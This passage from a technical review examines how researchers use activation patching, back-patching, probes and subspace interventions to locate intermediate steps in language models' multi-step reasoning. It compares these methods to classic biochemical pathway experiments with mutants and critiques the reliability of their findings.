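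They also combined a supplement with a block. They built a second representation of each intermediate by averaging the model's states over prompts that imply it, then split it into the part that lens directions can express and the remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the lens part at its original value, the rate fell to 6%. The remainder therefore acts mostly by altering the lens part in later layers, much as a restored early state in GPT-2 XL acts through later MLPs.

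A calculation with two intermediates shows the order more clearly. Opus 4.5 completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires computing 21 and then 42. At the last position, 21 was the first of the three to become the lens's top-ranked token. 42 followed about eight layers later, with the model's depth scaled to 100, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. These were also the depths at which patching affected the answer. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, accepts that models keep intermediate values in a kind of working memory, but expects the lens to be of limited use in practice.

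An experimenter can also estimate when a model uses an intermediate result by finding the step at which swapping it stops changing the answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tests models that compute a series of hidden vectors between the question and the answer instead of writing out their reasoning. It pairs two problems with the same last input but different intermediates, and copies the residual stream from one run (the donor) into the other. Copying at the start of the series changed the answer to the donor's in 90.1% of cases, compared with 71.5% at the second hidden step and 0.5% at the fifth. By the fifth step, replacing the intermediate at that position was almost always too late to affect the answer.

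### Back-patching: a supplement from the same run

These swaps start from questions that the model answers correctly. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examines questions that a model gets wrong even though it completes each step correctly on its own. For example, a model may complete "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with "Yoko Ono", but fail on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

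They built 82,020 such questions from the database Wikidata. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question that the model still answered correctly with either "Imagine" or "performer" left out.

Patchscopes, the method used to find where each step happens, copies a hidden state from the question into a second prompt. This prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder. The copied state replaces the placeholder's hidden state, and the model continues the text. If it then writes about John Lennon, the copied state counts as encoding John Lennon.

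On questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the intermediate first became readable at the word "Imagine", around layer 8 on average. The answer first became readable at the last word of the prompt, around layer 17. Biran and colleagues concluded that the lower layers find John Lennon and the upper layers then look up the spouse. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact the second step needs.

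Back-patching tests this idea. The experimenter runs the question once and saves a later layer's state at one position. They then run the same question again, put the saved state into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue. The partly processed state passes through some layers a second time.

| Model | Wrong answers tested | Corrected by patching at "Imagine" | Corrected by patching at the last word | Most layer pairs possible |
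|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% | 496 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% | 780 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% | 496 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% | 3,160 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% | 496 |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% | 630 |

A question counts as corrected in these percentages if *any* pair of source and target layers gave the right answer. Biran and colleagues do not state how many pairs they tried. The last column shows the maximum, L(L − 1)/2, which is the number of pairs in a model with L layers where the target is earlier than the source.

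They also report no control with random or unrelated patches, so the rate expected by chance is unknown. If each pair had a small probability p of producing the right answer by luck, and the pairs were independent, the probability of at least one success in n pairs would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a thousand, trying 496 pairs would correct 39% of the questions by luck, and trying 3,160 would correct 96%. Neighbouring pairs probably have similar effects, so the actual chance rate would be lower than the formula gives. But a disturbed model that already contains information about the relevant people could easily output the right name by accident, and the published rates are consistent with that.

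In LLaMA 2 13B, the successful patches at the last word mostly went from upper layers to lower ones, as the explanation predicts, which suggests that more than luck was involved. The evidence on timing is weaker. The intermediate became readable later in failing questions than in successful ones in four of the six models, by three layers in LLaMA 3 8B, but slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

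A proper baseline would patch in a state from an unrelated question, try all the same pairs and count successes the same way. Choosing one pair on half the questions and testing it on the other half would also help.

### Is a failing question like a mutant?

A model that fails a two-step question resembles a natural mutant that a supplement repairs. The model can't find the spouse of "the performer of Imagine", but it succeeds if the prompt names John Lennon. By the arginine rule, a strain that grows on an intermediate but not on its precursor has a block between the two. Here, that would put the fault in the step from "Imagine" to John Lennon.

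However, the model completes that step correctly when asked about it alone, because Biran and colleagues chose only questions where it does. Patchscopes could also read the intermediate at the word "Imagine", or its equivalent, in 41% to 78% of the failing questions, depending on the model. The rule gives the wrong block because naming John Lennon in the prompt both supplies the intermediate and makes it available from the first layer, so every later layer can use it.

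A failure that back-patching repairs is more like the mould's two pools of ornithine than like a lost enzyme. An intermediate has to be in the compartment where the next enzyme works, and a layer is a compartment of this kind. Back-patching takes its supplement from the failing run itself, so that run did not lack the intermediate. The patch only makes it available to earlier layers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, produced this fault deliberately. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-step questions used only one of two groups of facts. The model learned to answer new two-step questions whenever the second fact came from that group, even if the first did not. It always failed when the second fact came from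 the other group, although it could recall that fact on its own.

The intermediate did not cause the failure. Zhang and colleagues replaced its state after layer 5 with a state for the same entity from a different fact, which resembles cross-feeding between mutants. Early in training, this swap often made the model lose the answer. Later in training, the model usually kept the answer, and this change coincided with its improvement on new questions. Replacing the state with random noise made the answers worse, so the model was using that position.

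Their explanation is that the upper layers never learned the second step. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers just convert it into an output. The upper layers are trained to look up a fact about an intermediate only by the two-step questions, so only the lower layers can look up facts outside the practised group.

Two repairs support this. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the missing facts, presented as hidden states instead of words, and the model did substantially better on the questions it had failed. They also built a model that passes its states through the same four layers twice, so that the intermediate result returns to the layers that store the facts. This model answered every kind of two-step question. The repeated layers do on every run what back-patching does on a single run, without a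 search over layer pairs.

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found a further cause of failure in a natural model. They gave 568 questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is" to Llama 2 7B and compared how it ranked the right answer, Leopold, and two wrong ones. Of the three, the right answer ranked highest in 52.3% of cases, the intermediate, Maria, in 42.4%, and the answer to "Mozart's spouse is" in 5.3%.

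Maria has not accumulated here, although the result resembles the mutant that released anthranilic acid because it could not convert it. A transformer's state at one word can't depend on later words, so the state at "mother" is the same whether or not "'s spouse" follows. In the upper layers, that state already favours "Maria" as the output. When the last position collects it around layer 28, "Maria" becomes much more likely, and only a few layers remain to retrieve her husband's name. Yu and colleagues found that those layers do make "Leopold" more likely, but not by enough, so they only partly agree that the second step happens too late to access the knowledge it needs.

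Their remedy, back attention, runs the model once, lets a lower layer collect information from the higher layers of that pass, and then runs the model again. Adding it at layer 6 of four models and training only the new parts raised accuracy on Biran and colleagues' questions from 6.5–11.5% to 37.0–47.8%. Using the same layer for every question avoids the search that inflates the back-patching rates. But the comparison models had no extra training, so part of the gain could come from practice on this kind of question.

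A test on addition separates the two better, because Yu and colleagues trained all the models from scratch on the same problems. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer transformer 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%.

### Answers that appear before the intermediate

If a model works through the steps in order, the intermediate fact should become readable before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, report that it often does not. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B, using two-, three- and four-step questions from the MQuAKE dataset. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly both as a whole and one step at a time.

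The table compares the average layer at which the first intermediate became readable at the subject (such as "Dallas") with the layer at which the final answer became readable at the last word. The last column gives the share of questions in which the answer became readable at an earlier layer than the intermediate.

| Steps | GPT-J: first intermediate | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3: first intermediate | Llama 3: answer | Llama 3: answer first |
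|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On average, the answer came before the first intermediate only for four-step questions in Llama 3. For two-step questions, the intermediate came first on average, but the order was reversed in 37% of individual cases. The last column covers only the 258 two-step, 185 three-step and 116 four-step questions in which Patchscopes could read both items.

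Liu and colleagues explain this with a "recall-and-extract" account. In the lower layers, the MLPs recall many things associated with the words so far, possibly including the final answer. Attention in the upper layers then extracts whatever is relevant to the question. A model can follow the chain and also recall the answer directly, so the two routes add up. For the Dallas question, their formula becomes:

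P(Austin) ≈ P(chain) × P(Texas given Dallas) × P(Austin given Texas) + P(direct) × P(Austin given the direct route) + other routes

On this account, back-patching works by putting a state rich in relevant associations into the lower layers, not by giving a late intermediate more time. The lower layers are then more likely to recall the answer early, and that early recall influences which answer the upper layers select.

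Like back-patching, this measure is vulnerable to chance. The earliest readable layer is the layer of the first success among many attempts, so one lucky continuation can make an entity seem to appear early. Liu and colleagues note that states from low layers often produce random text containing common countries and cities, which are also common answers. When they repeated the analysis without the 90% of continuations least similar to the question, the answer still came first for four-step questions in Llama 3. This makes luck a less likely explanation for that case, though a country related to the question could also pass the filter.

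A readable answer may also have no effect on the output. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran each question with noise added to the subject, then copied single states from that run into a clean one. In GPT-J, replacing the low-layer states at the last few words lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the subject. In Llama 3, replacing the states at the last few words had a much smaller effect than replacing those at the subject. The evidence that early recall matters therefore comes mainly from GPT-J, while the answer comes before the first intermediate, on average, only in Llama 3, so the two findings support each other less than they would if they came from the same model.

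### Blocking the intermediate and then supplying it

The strict sequence and the recall-and-extract account both allow back-patching to work. They differ more when an experimenter removes the intermediate first.

| Experiment | If the steps run strictly in sequence | If the model also recalls the answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Texas | The model loses "Austin" | "Austin" becomes less likely but may survive |
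| Remove Texas, then supply it in a middle layer | "Austin" returns | "Austin" returns to its original level |
| Remove Texas, then supply California | The model answers "Sacramento" | "Sacramento" competes with "Austin" |
| Back-patch a failing question with the intermediate removed from the saved state | The question still fails | The patch may still work, if the state carries the answer |

The rescue in the second row can't distinguish the two accounts by itself. Suppose the intact score for "Austin" is 10, and removing Texas lowers it to 0 in a strictly sequential model but to 6 in a model with a direct route. If supplying Texas brings both scores back to 10, the recovery fraction is 100% in both models. Only the size of the loss differs, so a rescue table should include it next to each recovery fraction.

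Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, come closest to this design. They showed flags to Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text, and asked for the country's capital. For a Canadian flag, the expected steps are identifying Canada and then recalling Ottawa. They represented each country by a set of word directions, chosen to reconstruct how the model's state for that country differs from its states for others.

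One test replaced the flag with a plain grey image, which made the model answer wrongly, and then restored only the country-related part of the model's state. With 35 directions per country, this corrected about 85% of the answers. The opposite test kept the flag but replaced the country-related part with its value from the grey image, and most answers stayed correct. The country-related part was both sufficient to restore the answer and necessary to keep it in only 15% of the examples.

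The low figure for necessity is expected if the model can also reach the capital without identifying the country. It is more direct evidence for a second route than the order in which entities become readable, because it comes from an intervention. But the 35 directions may have missed some of what the model represents about Canada, or later layers may have recomputed the country from the flag. Huang and Wang suggest only that other components may support the original answers.

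Removing the country usually did not change the same model's answer, but their swaps redirected nearly every answer with as few as five directions per country. For example, replacing Canada with Australia changed the capital to Canberra. A swap can therefore show that a model will use an intermediate fact without showing that it needs one. This applies equally to the Sacramento result. Likewise, a mould may convert a compound that it does not normally make.

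How well the swaps worked also depended on how completely the directions described the country. Swaps using only words for the country itself, such as "Canada" and "Canadian", redirected fewer than half the capitals, even with the broadest set. The more effective sets included related words, and Huang and Wang excluded the names of the capitals from them. But the directions for different words overlap, so the swaps could still have transferred some information about the capital.

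They then added a third step by asking, for example, which province contains the capital. Swapping the country changed some of the final answers, and swapping the country and the capital together changed more. In a strict chain, a complete swap of the country would also change the capital, so swapping the capital as well would add nothing. The additional changes suggest either that the country swap was incomplete or that the model had found the original capital partly by another route.

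These tests do not fill a cell of a rescue table. The grey image withholds the input, like a medium without biotin. In the test that kept the flag, Huang and Wang removed the country but did not supply it again in a later layer. An experimenter could do so with the same tools, supplying Canada to the blocked model in one run and Australia in another.

Gurnee and colleagues used a broader block, removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and on finding answers in a passage hardly changed. A large loss is expected if the steps run in strict sequence, but some of the removed directions may represent the answer rather than the intermediate fact, at positions where the answer is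 not yet among the likely next words.

The same ablation reduced performance on mathematical word problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace the hidden intermediates. This resembles adding an intermediate to the growth medium, because each written result becomes part of the text that the model reads next. However, the ablated model has to produce each step itself, so the experimenter does not control what is added. Giving the model the correct first step in the prompt, or a wrong one, would be a better-controlled test.

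## Base-digit extraction: intermediates that are present but not used

An experimenter has to guess which intermediate facts a model might use to answer a question about Dallas, but in arithmetic, the candidates can be derived from a formula in advance. Darade and Thorat (2026) used such a formula in *Represented Is Not Computed* to test whether the quantities they could read from a network's activations also determined its answers.

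### A candidate pathway from a formula

The task is to report one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit's position D counts from the right, starting at 0. The textbook solution is

digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. In base 16, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so both of its digits are 15. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the steps are:

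1. The power Bᴰ is 16.
2. The quotient N / Bᴰ is 255 ÷ 16, or about 15.94.
3. The rounded quotient is 15.
4. The remainder after dividing 15 by 16 is 15, which is the answer.

For D = 2, the power is 256, the quotient is just under 1, and the answer is 0.

This gives a pathway with named intermediates, like the one from ornithine to arginine. A network could follow it or reach the same digit in some other way.

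Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30, then tested them on combinations of number and base absent from training. The three networks got 99.5%, 100% and 100% of the answers right, an average of 99.83%.

### Reading the intermediates

Darade and Thorat looked for the intermediates with linear probes, which are linear regressions that predict a quantity from the residual stream at one position and layer. A probe's R² is the share of the quantity's variance that the probe explains on held-out examples.

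| Quantity | Where it was most readable | R² from the network | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | The token for D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Quotient | The token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Rounded quotient | The token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | The position that predicts the answer's second character, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

These results look like a pathway. The power becomes most readable first, then the quotients at the same token, and then the answer at the end of the network. A regression on the three input numbers does much worse (last column), so the activations contain more information about these quantities than their simple correlations with the inputs provide.

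However, the quantities were also readable in untrained networks. Darade and Thorat rebuilt each network with its initial random weights and fitted the probes again. In some places, the intermediates were nearly as readable as they were after training. For the quotients, training closed at most 33% of the gap between the initial R² and a perfect score. It closed 98% of the gap for the power and 89% for the answer.

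An untrained network can't solve the task, so the quotients that a regression can read from it are not steps in a solution. Its random weights mix the inputs into hundreds of numbers at each position, and a regression can often combine those numbers into a quantity that the network never uses.

### Blocking and replacing one route

The token for D comes just before the output positions, where the network produces its answer, so only those positions can receive information from it. Darade and Thorat blocked attention from the output positions to the D token in some layers and left everything else unchanged.

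| Layers in which the outputs could not attend to D | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85% |
| All ten | 32.06% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |

The outputs depend most on what they collect in layer 1 from the state that layer 0 left at the D token. The quotients are already quite readable at that point, though they become most readable slightly later, so the timing alone does not show which quantity the outputs collect.

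Darade and Thorat tested this more directly by replacing the information. They ran each source prompt alongside a donor prompt with a different answer. Whenever the output positions attended to the D token, in any layer, they received the donor's information instead of the source's. The rest of the source run stayed the same.

| What differed in the donor | Source's answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
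| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

Suppose the source is N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, with the answer 15. If the D token passed on the rounded quotient, a donor with N = 100 would supply 6 instead of 15, and the answer would change to 6. If it passed on the power, a donor with B = 10 would supply 10 instead of 16. The outputs would then round 25.5 down to 25, divide by 16 and give the remainder, 9. In the experiment, neither kind of donor ever changed the answer, which contradicts the staged pathway. The outputs therefore get the position of the requested digit from the D token, and the information about N and B from elsewhere.

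Replacing the information in layer 1 alone gave the donor's answer in 68% of cases on average (43% to 81% across the three networks), so the value of D reaches the outputs through several layers.

The staged calculation could still happen at the output positions. Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention links that would keep the networks working, and found circuits that used 28% of the possible links between positions and still got 93.4% of answers right. In these circuits, N, B and D travelled to the outputs mostly by separate routes. Darade and Thorat did not work out whether the output positions combine them by calculating a power and a quotient or by a different method.

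The model might also have a backup path to the outputs that uses the D token's quotient only when N is not directly available. In the search, cutting the direct links from N reduced accuracy, which is some evidence against a complete backup.

### Compounds that are present but off the pathway

A cell also contains compounds that are not steps in the pathway under study. *An L-threonine transaldolase is required for L-threo-β-hydroxy-α-amino acid assembly during obafluorin biosynthesis* describes an example from the production of the antibiotic obafluorin. Mutants without the gene *obaG* stopped making obafluorin and accumulated two other compounds. These were probably side products, formed when the cell broke down a reactive aldehyde that does seem to belong to the pathway. Adding more of the aldehyde increased both compounds but did not restore obafluorin production.

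Tatum and Beadle treated accumulation as evidence that a compound was a normal intermediate. The obafluorin mutants show that this check can also mislead, because compounds outside a pathway can accumulate too. A compound belongs to the pathway only if a later step uses it.

The quotients at the D token may be by-products too. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so operations that help combine N, B and D at the outputs also run at the D token. Darade and Thorat suggest that this could leave related quantities there even though no later step depends on them.

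### A supplement that works by another route

The opposite error is to assume that a supplement that restores function must be a normal intermediate. Indole, which rescued some mutants that needed tryptophan, is an example. By 1951, the evidence that it was a normal intermediate seemed good. Haskins (1951) cited growth tests and cell extracts for the order anthranilic acid, indole, tryptophan. One mutant grew only on tryptophan, and its extracts apparently could not join indole to the amino acid serine.

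Biochemists later found that the normal enzyme makes tryptophan from indoleglycerol phosphate without letting free indole accumulate. Indole from the medium can enter the last reaction and rescue a mutant, but the intact mould does not pass free indole from one step to the next. Good (1952), writing about mutants that needed lysine, had warned that pathways inferred only from growth might at worst be "no more than concise methods of presenting experimental data".

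Patching can mislead in a similar way, especially when the experimenter searches for a patch that works. Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, which is useful because a network may represent a quantity along a direction that matches no single neuron. A common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), adjusts the direction until the patch produces the desired output.

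Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed what can go wrong using a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden values are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. The output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. The signal goes through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network with x = 1 and copies in values from a run with x = 5.

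| Copied from the other run | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction h₁ + h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patch has to raise h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 without changing h₁ − h₂, so it adds 2 to each. This sets h₂ to 2, a value it never has in normal use, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, but it creates a route that the intact network does not use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

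They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents the order of the two names. They searched first in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and then in the residual stream after that layer. A successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. They measured how much the patch reduced the logit difference between the names. A reduction of 100% means the model's average preference for the right name is gone.

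| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions of the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the MLP's second matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
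| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that could not influence the output by itself, the direction lost most of its effect. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect, and other tests also supported it. An MLP can contain many false directions. This one has 3,072 neurons, but its second matrix produces only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions cannot affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

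They obtained similar results for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a learned direction could change the Eiffel Tower's city from Paris to Rome, although patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. They also showed that such a patch has roughly the same effect as a ROME edit. This could explain why Hase and colleagues were able to edit a fact in layers where tracing had not located it, since the edit could open a new route instead of changing a stored fact.

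### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the part of a direction that has no effect on the output is an unreliable test. In the small network, h₃ is the obvious correct direction, but most of it does not lie along the output weights, (0, 2, 1). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along only the part that does gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would count the correct direction as an illusion too.

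The size of that drop depends on scaling. Makelov and colleagues' code stretches the remaining part to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues say this would make the drop larger, but in this network it restores the output to 5 for both the correct direction and the false one, h₁ + h₂. Without stretching, the false direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the correct direction's 1.8. Neither version of the test can identify the real route here, so Wu and colleagues' broader point holds.

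Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments on language models. The MLP direction in GPT-2 small made the model predict the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. In the factual experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction might have learned only to return the second fact's answer. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure in the network, not as an illusion.

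But their criticism of the test does not explain the result for the whole MLP. Patching the whole activation transfers everything the MLP normally represents about the order of the names, and this slightly strengthened the right answer. The MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they expect to find such directions in almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

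### Comparing a part with the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) bases a general check on this comparison. If we split an activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction separately add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole activation. In the small network, the sum is exact. Patching h₁ + h₂ changes the output by +4, h₁ − h₂ by −4, and h₃ by +4, for a total of +4, the same as patching the whole activation. Patching the false direction alone changes the output because the patch leaves out the direction that normally cancels its effect.

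Patching a single direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation, and methods that optimise for larger effects tend to find such directions. In the small network, patching the most effective direction would change the output from 1 to about 9.3, although the output in the source run is only 5. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of whole-state patching instead of maximising its own effect, most of the excess disappeared.

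They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside the effect of patching any learned direction. If only the learned direction has an effect, its success is not evidence that the network uses that location. The MLP direction in GPT-2 small fails this check, with an effect of 46.7% compared with −8% for the whole state. But the false direction in the small network passes, because patching it has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. The check shows whether an effect is too large for the network to have produced it at that location, but not whether the patch followed the normal route. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether the extra effect should count as an illusion.

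Patches can also put the network into a state that it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common methods, including DAS, can produce such states. Some are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

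Grant and colleagues built a small classifier to show this. They took the average difference between the activations of two classes, A and B, and added it to the activations of two class B examples. The network then classified both as A. For one example, the switch to A came entirely from a neuron that was inactive for every normal example of either class. Because the output was still the intended one, the experimenter would not have noticed this without checking the neurons. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gave the intended answer in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others.

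### Attention heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

A stricter test is to move an activation to a different prompt and see whether it has the same meaning there. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied four tests to attention heads in versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

1. **Necessity:** does ablating the head reduce performance on one kind of task more than on others?
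2. **Decoding:** can a linear probe read the task from the head's activation?
3. **Reversal:** after ablation, does restoring the head's own activation repair the damage?
4. **Transfer:** does the activation make the model perform the same computation in a prompt that asks for another one?

Restoring an ablated head everywhere always repairs the damage, so Quirke restored it only while the model processed the prompt or only while it produced the answer. This shows when the model depends on the head.

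When Qwen added and subtracted clock times, ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other tasks. Restoring the most important head's activation during the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it during the answer repaired only 6%. This suggested that the head might signal which operation to perform.

Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying the activation from a control prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it more, by 1.338. The patch had therefore moved something general about the context, not the instruction to add.

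Other heads gave similar results.

| Model and task | Damage repaired during the prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, properties of digits | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |

Such a head may be more like a coenzyme, a helper molecule that an enzyme needs to work, than like an intermediate. Vitamin B6, which rescued strain 299, forms a coenzyme that many enzymes use, but it does not determine which amino acid an enzyme produces.

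The transfer failures are not conclusive, though. Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and also checked whether the method could detect a transferable state. In Qwen, a vector known to represent a task raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In a small model trained to add and subtract, a patch overrode the instruction in one of three training runs, succeeding 94% of the time versus 33% for the best control. The other two runs did not form a compact state to transfer.

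The prompts in the main transfer tests also named the operation. Quirke replaced the activations of selected heads, so the original instruction could still reach the answer through other components. Darade and Thorat replaced everything that the outputs received from the D token, in every layer, and the answer followed the donor almost every time.

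## Indirect object identification: backup heads that hide a loss

When an experimenter disables a few attention heads, other heads may still carry the same information to the answer. Some later heads also change their output when an earlier head is disabled. Researchers first saw this in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the Mary and John task.

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) scored GPT-2 small by its margin, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model, perhaps because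 it also counts answers other than the two names as wrong.

### A circuit of 26 heads

A person could solve the task by listing the names, dropping any name that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues propose that 26 heads do much the same. The table shows the main route, where "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0 | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
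| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9 | Produce the same signal, using the output of previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |

Wang and colleagues found these groups in reverse order, starting from the logits. They paired each sentence with another from the same template that contained three unrelated names. They then patched each head's output on the second sentence into the first, along the direct path to the logits, while holding every other head at its original output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the margin most. These heads put more than half of their attention on "Mary", and a separate test showed that they copy whichever name they attend to.

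Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary". A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. It then collects a value vector from the positions it attends to. They patched each earlier head's contribution to the name movers' queries alone, and four heads stood out. Patching those four together made the name movers pay more attention to the first "John". Wang and colleagues then applied the same procedure to the values of these four, called S-inhibition heads, and traced their input back to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

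Wang and colleagues tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations changed the repeated name, and others reversed the positions so that the signal pointed to "Mary" instead of the first "John".

| Repeated name in the signal | Margin, original position | Margin, reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| John, as in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
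| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

margin ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Position is 1 if it is original and −1 if it is reversed. Name is 1 for John, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for Mary. Reversing the position is enough to make the model prefer "John", so this signal passes a transfer test of the kind that most of Quirke's heads failed.

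The position signal is a good candidate for a normal intermediate because the experiments show which heads produce it and which heads use it. Changing the position in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads caused at least 88% of the drop seen when patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name caused less than 8% of that drop.

Wang and colleagues also tested the account by changing the input. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they added an extra mention of John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%.

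Unlike the arginine experiments, which ordered steps by repairing blocks, this method orders them by breaking the links between them. The equivalent experiment would ablate the duplicate-token and induction heads and supply the saved outputs of the S-inhibition heads. If the proposed circuit is right, most of the margin should return.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages over sentences with unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%, far less than expected if these heads write the answer. Path patching had not revealed this resilience because it holds the other heads at their original outputs, which prevents them from compensating.

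They repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated and found that other heads now wrote the answer. They called eight of these heads "backup name movers".

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal with zero ablation. The average margin across their set of sentences fell by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. They also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin.

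| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Whole model's margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The margin also includes contributions from parts other than heads, so the columns do not add up exactly.)

The known backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.16. The eight backups therefore account for only about half of the compensation.

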